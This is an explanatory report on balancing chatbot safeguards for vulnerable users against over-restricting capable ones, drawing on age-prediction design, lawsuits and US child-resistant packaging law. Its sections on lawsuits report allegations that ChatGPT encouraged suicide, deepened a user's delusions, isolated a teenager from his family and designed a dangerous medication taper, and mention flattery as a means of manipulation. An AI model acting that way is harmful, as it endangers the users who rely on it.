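# Protecting vulnerable users of AI systems without locking out capable ones

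## What does it mean to protect vulnerable users without locking out capable ones?

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude answer questions from almost anyone, and some users are much more easily harmed than others. Companies therefore build safeguards, which are rules and filters that block certain topics, soften certain answers or bring in outside help. Some safeguards apply to everybody, and others apply only to users the system classifies as children or as being in distress. A safeguard can fail by missing someone it was meant to protect, or by blocking someone who was in no danger and had a good use for the help.

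Suppose three people ask an AI system how much of a common painkiller is dangerous. A nurse needs to know the amount, how it varies with body weight, and how much time a hospital has to treat an overdose. A 14-year-old whose last tablets did nothing for a headache needs the limit printed on the packet and advice to check with a parent or pharmacist before taking more. For an adult who is thinking of suicide, the number itself is harmful, so a good reply leaves it out and focuses on how the person is and who could help tonight.

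The full answer helps the nurse but could kill the adult in crisis. A refusal doesn't help the nurse, and it may also fail the 14-year-old, who needs to hear that this is an emergency if they have already taken too many tablets by accident. Giving the packet limit and a helpline number is adequate for the child but useless to the nurse, who already knew both. All three send the chatbot the same words, and any user can claim to be a nurse.

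Chatbots have responded more consistently to extreme cases than to ambiguous ones. The Associated Press (2025) reported on a study by the research institute RAND of how ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude responded to questions about suicide. The chatbots generally avoided answering the riskiest questions, such as requests for specific how-to guidance, but were inconsistent with less extreme prompts that could still do harm. Those models are now several generations old, but the difficulty is less dated because it comes from information missing from the question.

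In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) measured how much the safety of an answer depends on who is asking. They put health and finance questions to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, then had OpenAI's o3 score the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once for a user with a specific profile. Professionals in health care and financial advice wrote the profiles, which covered low, medium and high vulnerability. The answers scored about 5, "safe", for the generic user, but the same answers scored 3, "somewhat unsafe", for highly vulnerable users. For users of low vulnerability they scored between 5 and 6, so the generic score was, if anything, too cautious for them. The researchers did not validate o3's scores against human experts, so the exact differences deserve little weight. The drop for highly vulnerable users is more reliable,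 since it appeared for all three models in both fields.

Users may not be able to fully close this gap by explaining their situation. In a second experiment, the same researchers added up to five facts about the user to the question, and the gap remained in part whether they chose the facts people said they would disclose or the ones professionals thought most relevant.

### Who is vulnerable, and who is capable

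A vulnerable user is someone whose age, illness, disability, crisis or other circumstances make them more likely than most people to be harmed by what an AI system says or does. A capable user is someone who can use the unrestricted system without suffering the harm that a safeguard is meant to prevent. Many capable users are old or disabled, and some are teenagers.

Because the definition of a capable user refers to a particular harm, one person can be capable with respect to one safeguard and vulnerable with respect to another. Someone with epilepsy might use a chatbot for recipes and tax forms at no more risk than anyone else, but one wrong answer about medication could kill them. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a lawsuit in which the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the anti-seizure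 medicine that was keeping her alive. The allegation does not depend on her age. Age is also not among the examples that Kempermann and colleagues gave their professionals for judging vulnerability. Those examples included high debt, isolation, chronic illness and low technical literacy, and the label "high" was reserved for people in whom several such risks compound.

Vulnerability also comes and goes. The nurse who asked about the painkiller at noon, on a ward, may ask again at three in the morning after a terrible day, from the same account and in the same words. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a suit by a man with bipolar disorder who alleges that the chatbot deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. Bipolar disorder comes in episodes, so a person who has it may be a capable user one month and a vulnerable one the next.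 If a company labels an account once and never updates the label, it will be wrong some of the time.

Some harms affect capable users almost as much as vulnerable ones. In Transformer's *Why pressure on AI child safety could also address frontier risks*, Sonia Livingstone, a social psychologist at the London School of Economics who studies children online, points to the flattery built into leading chatbots and calls adults "equally vulnerable to manipulation and persuasion". If she is right, the remedy is to remove flattery for everyone. Capable users would lose little, since few of them need the flattery. But removing medical facts for everyone would be a serious loss to the nurse, which is why companies try to tell users apart.

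### Two errors

A safeguard has four possible outcomes, depending on whether it acts on a user and whether that user needed protection. The painkiller question illustrates all four.

| | The user needed protection | The user did not need protection |
|---|---|---|
| **The user got protection** | Correct: the adult in crisis gets support and no number | Error: the nurse gets a helpline and no answer |
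| **The user got no protection** | Error: the adult in crisis gets the number | Correct: the nurse gets a full answer |

What happened to the nurse is over-restriction, which means refusing or weakening help that would have been safe and useful for the person asking. Safeguards that depend on age can also fail in two other ways. A missed minor is a person under 18 whom the system treats as an adult, and a wrongly flagged adult is an adult whom the system treats as under 18.

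Mistakes about age only partly match the errors in the table, and both errors would still occur with a perfect age check. A system can correctly establish that a user is 35 and still miss a crisis, or that a user is 17 and still withhold information the user could have used safely, such as information about a sick parent's medicines. Occasionally, an adult wrongly flagged as a minor turns out to need the protection.

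Tightening a given safeguard usually means missing fewer vulnerable users but wrongly restricting more capable ones. Suppose a system estimates the probability that each account belongs to a minor and restricts accounts above a cut-off. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 accounts, 100 of them belonging to minors, a high cut-off restricts 80 minors and 90 adults. If the company lowers the cut-off and the system now restricts 95 minors and 270 adults, it misses 15 fewer minors but wrongly restricts 180 more adults. The pattern is general because lowering a cut-off can only add accounts to the restricted group, and some of them will belong to adults.

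The right cut-off depends on how bad each error is. If a company considers missing a minor nine times as bad as wrongly flagging an adult, it minimizes expected harm by restricting every account with more than a one-in-ten chance of belonging to a minor. At exactly one in ten, the expected harms are equal, because 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 × 1. Much of the disagreement over age checks is about how much worse one error is than the other, though people seldom put a number on it.

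A better design can reduce both errors. Better signals might let the system catch 95 minors while flagging only 90 adults. A quick, private way for adults to prove their age would shorten the disruption for those flagged. The company can also change what the restrictions block. If a restricted user who asks about the painkiller still learns the warning signs of poisoning and whom to call, a wrong flag does less harm, so the company can flag more accounts.

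### Two steps in every age-sensitive safeguard

An age-sensitive safeguard determines who the user is and then what changes for that user. Either step can fail even if the other works.

Age assurance, the first step, is any method of establishing a user's age or age group. Age inference, which companies also call age prediction, means guessing age from behaviour, text or voice without asking for proof. Age verification means establishing age from proof the user supplies, such as an identity document. Facial age estimation means estimating age from a picture of the user's face. A company can combine these methods. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) introduced ChatGPT's age prediction in January 2026. The system draws on signals such as the age of the account and its usual hours of activity, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI adds age prediction to ChatGPT to strengthen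 teen safety*.

No method can determine every user's age, so somebody has to choose how the system treats users when it cannot tell. A fail-safe design treats a user of unknown age as a child, while a fail-open design treats that user as an adult. In *Building towards age prediction* (2025), OpenAI chose the fail-safe design. When it lacks confidence or information about a user's age, it will "default to the under-18 experience" and give adults ways to prove their age. The burden in doubtful cases therefore falls on adults. OpenAI openly ranked teen safety ahead of privacy and freedom, and its chief executive, Altman (2025), acknowledged in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* that these principles conflict.

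For the second step, OpenAI's announcement listed some quite different changes. ChatGPT would block graphic sexual content for users under 18, and in rare cases of acute distress the company might involve the police. Losing access to that content is minor for a wrongly flagged adult, but a mistake in the second case could send police to their home. The gentler and more common changes concern tone and emphasis. In its principles for under-18 users, OpenAI commits to "neither condescending to them nor treating them as adults", which is an attempt to avoid both errors in a single answer.

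Parental controls leave both steps to a parent, who links a teenager's account and then chooses settings such as the hours when the teenager cannot use ChatGPT. OpenAI called these controls the most reliable way for families to guide how ChatGPT is used while it built age prediction. The controls work only if a parent takes part. Common Sense Media (2026), an American group that advises families on media, surveyed 1,204 children aged 9 to 17, and more than four in ten said no parent or guardian had ever talked with them about AI safety.

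### Why companies began to act

Very many young people now use AI systems, mostly for ordinary things. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Of these, 82% had used AI to look up information, 68% had asked it for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. Those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness, though Gallup could not tell whether loneliness led them to AI or AI made them lonelier. The survey included people both under and over 18, and a 17-year-old and a 19-year-old asking for advice may differ very little.

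Nearly half of American 9- to 12-year-olds have used a chatbot or AI companion, according to Common Sense Media data in *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (Chatterjee, 2026), but OpenAI's parental controls accept linked accounts only from age 13. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) found that just over half of American teenagers had used chatbots for help with schoolwork, while 12% had received emotional support from them. A safeguard that shut teenagers out would prevent much more homework help than dangerous conversation.

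Lawsuits over suicides made this urgent. In autumn 2024, a family sued Character.AI, whose app lets people talk with invented characters. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), the judge let most of the claims proceed and rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output. In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine brought the first such suit against OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had isolated their 16-year-old son, Adam, from his family and become his suicide coach.

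OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. In a court filing reported in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described suicidal thoughts going back several years before he used it. If the count is accurate, the system repeatedly detected signs of danger, but suggesting that he seek help did not keep him safe.

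Three weeks after the Raines sued, OpenAI announced plans for age prediction and parental controls. Character.AI stopped letting teenagers hold back-and-forth conversations with its characters, a change that Egypt Independent also reported in the context of the lawsuits. OpenAI planned to sort its users and adjust what each group gets, while Character.AI removed a feature for all teenagers, including those who had used it without harm.

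The litigation grew and widened beyond children. A lawyer for a later group of plaintiffs told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI had designed its GPT-4o model to entangle users emotionally "regardless of age, gender, or background". By December 2026 the California courts were coordinating 33 suits against the company, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Florida sued in June, and eight state attorneys general sued in October. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) summarise the states' main charge as unfounded claims of safety. The states also accuse OpenAI of using children's data without proper consent and of doing too little to find out which users are children. Those two complaints conflict somewhat, since a company has to examine some information about every user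 to identify the children.

One of the newer cases shows how little a topic filter can do. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died by suicide, said ChatGPT had led the boy to believe that a character like his was bound to suffer. By his count, the words "eudaimonia", the Greek term for a life well lived, and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. A filter that blocked these ideas would lock out philosophy students and many other capable users, while one that looked only for graphic content would have let the whole exchange through.

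### An older law with a similar problem

Child-resistant packaging has to protect young children without keeping adults from their medicine. Under the Poison Prevention Packaging Act of 1970, the US federal government requires many medicines and household chemicals to come in packaging that most children under five cannot open in a set time and most adults can. A cap that was too hard to open would protect children but leave people with weak or arthritic hands without their tablets. The rules therefore require each design to be tried on a panel of children and a panel of older adults. A design passes this two-panel test only if enough of the children fail to open it and enough of the older adults succeed. Whether anything like it could work for a chatbot is uncertain, partly because a cap works without anyone guessing who is holding the bottle. Everyone gets the same cap, and their strength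 and understanding determine whether they can open it. A 14-year-old and a nurse can type the same question equally well, so a chatbot's designers have to find some other way to tell them apart.

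## How does packaging law test a cap on both children and older adults?

The amended *Poison Prevention Packaging Act* (CPSC, 2008) defines "special packaging" as packaging that is "significantly difficult for children under five years of age to open" within a reasonable time and "not difficult for normal adults to use properly". A package can meet this definition even if some children get into it.

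The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), a federal agency, has run the Act since 1973. It decides which products need special packaging, including aspirin, most prescription medicines taken by mouth, many drain cleaners and some furniture polishes. Packages containing more than one gram of the painkiller acetaminophen generally need it too.

CPSC sets the result that a package must reach and the procedure for measuring it, but the Act does not let it prescribe a design. Manufacturers can meet the standard with a cap that people push down while turning, a pouch that needs scissors, or an entirely new design. CPSC does not approve packages before they go on sale. According to its guidance for businesses, the company that fills the package certifies that it complies, and anyone may run the tests if they follow the protocol.

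This freedom allowed manufacturers to improve both child resistance and ease of use for adults. CPSC's *Requirements for the Special Packaging of Household Substances* (1995), which introduced the present adult test, reported that newer reclosable packages kept out 97% to 100% of children, while 95% to 99% of people aged 60 to 75 could use them. Several manufacturers had argued that making a cap easier for adults would also make it easier for children. One commenter submitted graphs as evidence, but two of the five packages shown apparently scored at least 96% on both tests.

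### The child panel

The child panel is made up of groups of 50 children aged 42 to 51 months. The current rules, in eCFR's *Poison Prevention Packaging*, set the mix of ages in each group and require nearly equal numbers of boys and girls. The test takes place somewhere familiar to the children, such as their nursery school, and no more than a fifth of a group may come from any one site.

In the child test, a tester gives two children identical closed packages and asks them to try to open them. The tester may not call it a game, let it become a race or offer a reward. For five minutes the children may bang the package, pry at it, move to the floor, talk about it and watch each other, but neither may try the other's package. If either child hasn't opened the package by then, the tester opens another one in front of them at normal speed, without explaining how it works. The tester then tells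 them they may use their teeth, unless both already have, and gives them five more minutes. Afterwards the tester warns them never to open packages like this when they are alone.

At least 85% of the children must fail to open the package before the demonstration, and at least 80% must fail over the full ten minutes.

Manufacturers disliked that testers told children they could use their teeth. They complained that children then put the package straight into their mouths and ignored the demonstration they had just seen, and they asked for the permission to come before the demonstration. CPSC kept the order. It reasoned that children use their teeth at home but may hold back in front of a stranger, and that nobody had data showing a different order would be closer to real life. A change could also have made new results hard to compare with 20 years of old ones.

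Some manufacturers also wanted younger children on the panel, because two-year-olds were involved in almost half of the poisonings. CPSC refused, since a cap that stopped only two-year-olds would leave older children unprotected. The panel is already somewhat lenient because it leaves out children aged 52 to 59 months, the most capable of those the Act protects.

The condition of the package matters as well as the age of the child. In the staff presentation *Poison Prevention Packaging Act Testing Issues*, Smith and Barone (2005) advised testers to give children packages in their easiest-to-open condition and adults packages in their hardest-to-open condition. If a cap loosens with use, for example, children should get worn caps and adults new ones.

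### When to stop testing children

A clearly good or clearly bad package needs only one group of 50. For anything in between, the tester adds further groups, up to 200 children, and counts all the openings so far. These are the limits for the full ten minutes:

| Children tested so far | Pass | Continue | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0–5 openings | 6–14 | 15 or more |
| 100 | 6–15 | 16–24 | 25 or more |
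| 150 | 16–25 | 26–34 | 35 or more |
| 200 | 26–40 | none | 41 or more |

Similar limits apply to openings in the first five minutes. A package passes on the first group with three or fewer and fails with 11 or more.

Suppose that exactly 20% of all children in the age range could open a certain package within ten minutes, which makes it only just acceptable. In a group of 50, ten children would open it on average, but the count varies by chance. If p is the share of children who can open the package, the probability that exactly k of the 50 open it is C(50, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(50 − k), where C(50, k) is the number of ways to choose k children out of 50. A package passes on the first group if no more than five children open it, so its chance of passing is the sum of these probabilities for k from 0 to 5. That chance is about 5% for a package that 20% of children can open and about 62% for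 one that 10% can open.

Packages that 10% or 20% of children can open rarely fail on the first group. The 20% package fails there about 6% of the time and goes on to a second group 89% of the time. Its overall chance of passing is close to even because the limits are centered on its average count. At each of the first three stages, the limits for passing and failing are five openings below and five above that average (10 of 50, 20 of 100, 30 of 150), and the final limit of 40 out of 200 equals it. The 10% package passes by the end of the second group at least 96% of the time. A package that 30% of children can open fails on the first group more than half the time.

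These figures use only the ten-minute count. A package must also pass the five-minute count, so its real chance of passing overall can be lower. The figures also assume that each child's result is independent, but the children work in pairs and may copy each other. If one child's success makes the partner's more likely, counts vary more from group to group, and a poor package will pass on the first 50 children a little more often.

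### Packs that hold single doses

A blister pack, in which each tablet has its own sealed pocket, needs a different definition of failure, because a child who gets one tablet out may be in no danger. Under the rules in eCFR, a child defeats the pack by getting to the number of tablets that could seriously harm a 25-pound (11.4 kg) child, or to more than eight, whichever is lower. If three tablets could cause serious illness, a child defeats the pack by opening three, and if it would take 20, by opening nine. At least 80% of the children must stay below the limit for the full ten minutes.

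The same blister could pass with a mild medicine and fail with a strong one. Some manufacturers argued that blisters are inherently child-resistant because a child has to open the pockets one at a time. CPSC answered that 80% to 90% of children could get at least one dose out of ordinary single-dose packs. Rosanne Soloway, who spoke for the American Association of Poison Control Centers, had described cases in which one tablet of certain medicines left a child in a coma with brain damage.

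The tester also has to judge what counts as access to a tablet. A tooth hole in the blister may not matter if the tablet is hard, but a child could suck a crumbly tablet out through the same hole. CPSC therefore counts every pocket from which the child has removed or could remove any of the product.

### The senior-adult panel

Until the 1990s, the adult panel had 100 people aged 18 to 45. CPSC replaced them with older people after finding that many adults left difficult caps off or loose. The present senior-adult panel has 25 people aged 50 to 54, 25 aged 55 to 59 and 50 aged 60 to 70. Seventy per cent are women, partly because women still did most of the child care and partly because they are less strong on average, which makes the test harder to pass.

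Each person works alone, with only the instructions that a customer would get. They have five minutes to read the instructions, open the package and close it. The tester then hands them a second, identical package, which they have one minute to open and close. A person succeeds if they open the first package in time, and both open and properly close the second in time. A package passes if at least 90 of the 100 people succeed.

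The long first period gives people time to learn an unfamiliar design. The short second period checks that they can then use the package quickly, since few people at home will spend five minutes on a cap. Testers do not mention the time limits because doing so might make people anxious. Anyone who gives up counts as a failure, provided they can use ordinary packages. One commenter wanted to exclude people who gave up within the first two minutes, but CPSC replied that these people would probably give up at home too, and so were among those most likely to misuse a cap.

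Closing the package matters as much as opening it. When nobody can tell by looking whether adults have closed their packages properly, CPSC gives the ones that appear closed to children, who try to open them under the usual child test. If the children open more than 20% of these, each opening above that share counts as an adult failure. Suppose five of 100 adults fail outright and 95 seem to succeed. Children may open 19 of the 95 packages (20%) without penalty. If they open 24, the five extra openings bring the failures to ten, and the package passes with exactly 90% of adults succeeding.

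### How often a borderline package passes

The adult test has no second group for close results, so chance plays a larger part in it. The same formula as before, with 100 people and a limit of ten failures, gives these probabilities:

| Share of eligible older adults who can use the package | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 80% | under 1% |
| 85% | 10% |
| 88% | 33% |
| 90% | 58% |
| 92% | 82% |
| 95% | 99% |

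In comments described in CPSC's *Requirements for the Special Packaging of Household Substances* (1994), manufacturers said that a package would need to score about 95% to be sure of consistently passing a 90% threshold, and the arithmetic supports this. CPSC then proposed testing up to 400 adults, in groups of 100, whenever a result was close. Manufacturers objected to the cost, and CPSC went back to a single panel.

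CPSC's reason was that removing borderline packages was not its top priority. Its earlier tests support this reasoning. The two hardest packages scored 95.3% and 92.5% with people aged 18 to 45, which met the old standard, but only 79.8% and 76.8% with people aged 51 to 70. If the older group's rates held under the new test, each package would have less than a 1% chance of passing. A single panel of 100 people is much less reliable at distinguishing a package with an 88% success rate from one with a 92% success rate.

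The protocol sets no limit on repeat attempts either. A manufacturer who tried an 88% package on three separate panels would have about a 70% chance of passing at least once. The main protection is that manufacturers must send CPSC samples of their packaging, and CPSC can test a design itself.

### Who is a normal adult?

The Act requires packaging that normal adults can use without difficulty, but it does not define a normal adult. CPSC had been working on the new test since 1983, and in January 1995 its commissioners voted 2–0 for a test panel aged 60 to 75 (CPSC, 1995). Within weeks, an industry group called the Coalition for Responsible Packaging raised a new objection, arguing that the panel was unlawful because older people were not normal adults in the sense of the Act.

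Some manufacturers argued that only normal adults belonged on the panel. They cited another part of the Act, which allows some ordinary packaging for "elderly or handicapped persons unable to use" the child-resistant kind, and took it to mean that Congress had divided adults into the normal, the elderly and the disabled.

CPSC noted that the exemption is for people "unable" to use the packaging, and many older people can use it. A 1970 Senate report also described normal adults as "the broad range of the adult population" without handicaps that hinder their use of such packaging. The bill's history supported the same reading. The House wanted child-resistant packaging only for one size of each product, meant for homes with young children, whose parents would mostly be between 18 and 45. The Senate wanted it for nearly everything, because children also find medicine in other people's homes.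 Congress adopted the Senate's version, under which adults of every age would buy and open these packages.

As a compromise, one commenter suggested including older people in the panel but first giving them the package under test and excluding anyone who could not open it. CPSC replied that every package would then score 100%. CPSC was right, because even if nine out of ten older people could not open a cap, the test would count only those who already had. The same problem affects any test that selects its participants by the result it is meant to measure.

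But this reply does not establish how weak or old a person can be and still count as normal. CPSC acknowledged that no single point separates difficult packaging from the rest, and said that Congress had left the choice to the agency. It also had an argument that did not depend on the definition. Between 22% and 64% of people aged 18 to 45, depending on the type of package, had rated typical child-resistant packages as difficult, even though those packages had passed the old test. People can open a cap within five minutes and still find it difficult. CPSC considered asking panel members for their opinion, but that would have made the test less objective. It used older people instead, reasoning that a cap most of them can manage will give younger people little trouble.

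In the end CPSC lowered the age range from 60–75 to 50–70, partly to make compliance easier for manufacturers, and the Coalition endorsed the rule. The change made little difference for the hardest packages. Two that scored 79.8% and 76.8% with people aged 51 to 70 scored 76.3% and 76.0% with people aged 61 to 75. The change probably allowed some borderline packages to pass.

### Who is missing from the panels

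The rules in the eCFR exclude from both panels anyone with an obvious physical or mental disability, or with any illness or injury, even a temporary one, that would interfere with taking part. Adults must also read and sign a consent form, which excludes anyone who cannot read it, whether because they never learned to read or because they forgot their glasses. People with less visible conditions, such as some forms of arthritis, may take part if they can do the test.

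A screening test excludes a few more participants. Anyone who cannot open the child-resistant package in the first five minutes gets two ordinary packages, one with a snap cap and one with a screw cap, and has a minute for each. If they cannot open and close both, the tester discards their result and recruits someone else. This avoids the circularity that CPSC objected to, because the ordinary packages are the same whatever design is being tested. A cap that people with normal strength cannot open will still fail.

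However, the screening tends to raise scores. CPSC first planned to screen everybody, but testing firms reported that handling so many packages frustrated and confused people, so it now screens only those who fail to open the package being tested. Suppose 87 of 100 people open it, and four of the 13 who fail also can't open the ordinary packages. Excluding those four raises the success rate from 87% to nearly 91% (87 of 96), which puts a failing package on course to pass.

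A 90% score therefore applies only to people aged 50 to 70 who have no obvious disability, can read the form and can open an ordinary bottle. The share of all older people who can use the package will usually be lower. People aged 71 to 75, whom the final panel leaves out, did significantly worse in CPSC tests than those aged 60 to 70.

### Ordinary caps for people who need them

The Act lets a company sell one size of a non-prescription product in ordinary packaging, for people who cannot manage a child-resistant cap, as long as it also sells popular sizes in child-resistant packaging. The ordinary package must carry a conspicuous label, "This package for households without young children", or "Package not child-resistant" if the longer text does not fit. Some strong drain cleaners cannot be sold this way. If a company fails to supply popular sizes in child-resistant packaging, CPSC can,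 after a hearing, order it to use only child-resistant packaging.

CPSC has made other exceptions for particular products. Products that have to come in aerosol cans, or in metal containers with metal caps, still face the old adult test, which uses people aged 18 to 45 and a single five-minute period. CPSC kept that test for them because in 1995 it had no test data showing that older people could use the versions on sale. Some medicines need no special packaging. For example, CPSC exempted certain contraceptive pills, sold in dispensers that help women keep track of their doses, because the pills have low toxicity. According to CPSC, almost 10,000 children a year swallowed birth control pills without serious problems.

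The rule for prescription medicines is simpler. The pharmacist uses a child-resistant package unless the prescriber orders an ordinary one or the customer asks for it. The Act does not require the customer to be old or disabled, or to give a reason, so someone who finds the child-resistant cap a nuisance can get an ordinary bottle as easily as someone with weak hands. In both cases, the bottle no longer protects a visiting grandchild.

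## Did child-resistant packaging save lives, and where did it fail?

In 1972, as child-resistant caps were coming into use, 216 American children under five died of accidental poisoning. The number fell to 42 in 1992 and 17 in 2018, according to CPSC figures in Bragg (2025), *Annual Report on Pediatric Poisoning Fatalities and Injuries*. Caps do not explain the whole decline. Nearly half of the drop between 1972 and 1992 had happened by 1974, the year the packaging requirement was extended to prescription medicines. Fatal accidents of every kind were also becoming rarer among children, and in the 1980s many families stopped giving children aspirin after doctors linked it to Reye's syndrome, a rare but dangerous illness. To measure the caps' effect, researchers had to estimate how many children would have died without them.

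### Estimating the deaths that did not happen

Gregory Rodgers, who worked in CPSC's economics directorate, made the best-known estimate in *The Safety Effects of Child-Resistant Packaging for Oral Prescription Drugs* (1996). Rodgers took the yearly rate at which children under five died from swallowing prescription medicines between 1964 and 1992, and fitted a time-series regression, which divides the changes in a rate among several possible causes. In simplified form, the model is:

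death rate = a + b × (long-term trend) + c × (medicines used per person) + d × (packaging rule in force)

The trend term accounts for whatever was making children safer anyway, and the term for medicines used accounts for changes in how many tablets people keep at home. After both adjustments, d is the effect of the packaging. Rodgers estimated it at 1.40 fewer deaths per million children a year (95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.95), a reduction of about 45%. That implies roughly 1.7 deaths per million, compared with 3.1 without the packaging.

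The United States had about 17.5 million children under five from 1974 to 1992, so the reduction comes to about 460 deaths avoided over those 19 years. The Los Angeles Times' *Child-Resistant Packaging a Proven Lifesaver* (1996) gives the same figure. The confidence interval corresponds to a range of about 280 to 640 deaths.

In *The Effectiveness of Child-Resistant Packaging for Aspirin* (2002), Rodgers applied the same kind of model to aspirin deaths, again allowing for the trend and for how much aspirin people used. He estimated that the caps reduced the death rate by 34%, avoiding about 90 deaths between 1973 and 1990. The two studies' estimates add up to about 550 lives saved. In *Child Resistant Packaging Saves Lives*, CPSC staff had earlier estimated about 700 for the same two groups of medicines, after allowing for the general decline in accidental deaths among children.

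All three estimates come from the agency that administers the law. They also have no comparison group, because the whole country got the caps at the same time. If something else began to prevent prescription-drug deaths around 1974, too suddenly for the trend term to absorb, the model would count it as an effect of packaging. The confidence interval does not cover that kind of error. Still, the error would have to be large to account for the entire 45% reduction.

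### The lulling effect

The economist W. Kip Viscusi doubted that child-resistant caps had reduced poisonings at all. *The Lulling Effect* (Viscusi, 1984) found no significant effect on aspirin poisoning rates, but an upward shift since 1972 in the rate at which children swallowed painkillers. *Consumer Behavior and the Safety Effects of Product Safety Regulation* (Viscusi, 1985) reported no downward shift in poisonings from capped products in general, and an increase in poisonings from related products without caps.

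Viscusi's explanation was partly that parents had become less careful. Some left caps off because they were hard to open. Others thought of the bottle as "child proof" and let children get nearer to it, and parents also became less careful with medicines that had no special cap. Viscusi called this the lulling effect, but strictly the term means taking less care because of a belief that a safeguard offers protection, which doesn't describe leaving off a stiff cap. An easier cap may persuade people to close the bottle, but it won't make those who trust the cap store the bottle out of children's reach.

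Parents leaving bottles open and children coming across bottles more often would each have to be very common to cancel the benefit of a good cap alone, but their effects multiply. Suppose a closed cap stops 80% of the children who would have got into an ordinary bottle. If parents close every bottle but children come across bottles twice as often, poisonings still fall by 60%. If parents also leave half the bottles open, children get into all of the open bottles they find and a fifth of the closed ones, or 60% overall. With twice as many finds, poisonings end up 20% higher than before the caps.

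Clarke and Walton (1979) had already found the opposite for aspirin. In *Effect of Safety Packaging on Aspirin Ingestion by Children*, they used data from poison control centers and the National Center for Health Statistics to compare ingestions before the requirement with those two to three years after it. They estimated that the caps had cut ingestions of baby aspirin by 45% to 55% and of other aspirin by 40% to 45%.

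The researchers disagree partly because they compared different things. Viscusi looked for a change beyond the existing pattern. A simple before-and-after comparison can't separate the caps' effect from a decline that was already under way. But failing to detect a change beyond the existing pattern doesn't show that there was none. Viscusi wrote that any benefit from CPSC's regulations as a whole was "too small to estimate reliably", which is a weaker claim than saying they had no benefit.

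| Study | Outcome | Period | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarke and Walton | Children swallowing aspirin | Before the caps and two to three years after | The earlier level | Down 40–55% |
| Viscusi | Poisonings from capped products and related uncapped ones | Before and after caps arrived in the 1970s | The earlier pattern | No downward shift for capped products, a rise for uncapped ones |
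| Rodgers (1996) | Deaths from prescription medicines | 1964–1992 | Trend and medicine use | Down 45% |
| Rodgers (2002) | Deaths from aspirin | Up to 1990 | Trend and aspirin use | Down 34% |

Rodgers's studies are good evidence against the claim that the caps did nothing for safety. They do not show that Viscusi was wrong about poisonings, because nearly all poisoned children survive. In 2023 there were 90 deaths and an estimated 67,000 emergency department visits, so deaths could fall sharply while total poisonings barely changed. Caps alone might produce that pattern. *Paediatric poisoning fatalities*, a recent review, describes child-resistant containers mainly as a way of delaying a child until an adult can step in. A child who needs eight minutes to open a bottle may still be counted as a poisoning but may have swallowed two tablets instead of twenty.

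It is still unclear whether child-resistant caps led to more poisonings from products without them. Rodgers counted only deaths from medicines that the rule covered, so neither study would include a child who swallowed something else because the family had become less careful. Any such effect was too small to stop national deaths from all poisons from falling from 149 in 1973 to 55 in 1983, but they might have fallen further if parents had stayed as careful as before. A switch from aspirin to other painkillers could explain at least some of the rise that Viscusi found, since more children would swallow those painkillers even if nobody had become careless. Viscusi acknowledged that the effect of the rule could not be separated from other changes in behavior during the 1970s.

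On this evidence, child-resistant caps very probably saved several hundred children's lives. Lulling, where parents take less care because they trust the caps, may have reduced the benefit. Nobody has measured by how much, but it did not cancel out the reduction in deaths.

### Why adults left the caps off

CPSC came to agree with part of Viscusi's diagnosis. It based its case for a panel of older adults on evidence that adults were disabling the caps. In 1994, more than 20 years after the first caps, emergency departments treated an estimated 130,000 children under five for actual or suspected poisoning.

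The most direct evidence came from a survey of about 3,000 consumers:

| What people had done | Number of people | Share who blamed difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Left the child-resistant cap off | 313 | 42% |
| Moved the contents to another container | 389 | 43% |
| Replaced the cap with an ordinary one | 232 | 59% |

In total, difficulty accounted for about 47% of these 934 cases. It was the largest reason CPSC reported, but slightly more than half of the cases had some other explanation, and an easier cap might have made no difference to those. The trouble was not limited to people with weak hands, since many of the 800 younger adults who had rated typical packs also found them difficult.

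Children got at medicines that adults had left unprotected. In one study of accidental ingestions, 17% of the medicines had been sold in child-resistant packaging but were not properly secured in it when the child found them. Another 40% had never been bought in such packaging. At most 43%, then, came from a properly closed child-resistant pack that the child managed to open. A second study, of about 2,000 ingestions, found that 18% of the reclosable containers had a loose cap or none. For the more toxic drugs in that study, the child-resistant cap was off or loose in about 6% of cases, someone had moved the contents to another container in 17%, and the package was not child-resistant in 18%.

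A report from the CDC, the federal public health agency, has similar figures for prescription drugs. Adults had not properly closed the cap in 18% of incidents and had kept the medicine in another container in 25%. Nearly half of the medicines had been in the kitchen, and only 8% in the bathroom.

Manufacturers objected that the new adult test was about convenience and had little to do with safety. Congress had seen the connection in 1970, when it feared that adults would not properly close packaging they found difficult, or would move the contents to another container. A cap protects children only when it is closed, so its protection is the share of children it stops multiplied by the share of the time adults keep it closed.

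Suppose a stiff cap stops 95% of children but adults leave it off 40% of the time, while an easier cap stops 85% and adults leave it off 10% of the time. The stiff cap protects the child 57% of the time (0.95 × 0.60) and the easier one 76.5% (0.85 × 0.90). If CPSC tested caps only on children, it would prefer the stiff one. Ease of use for adults therefore helps keep children safe, whether or not adults' comfort matters in itself.

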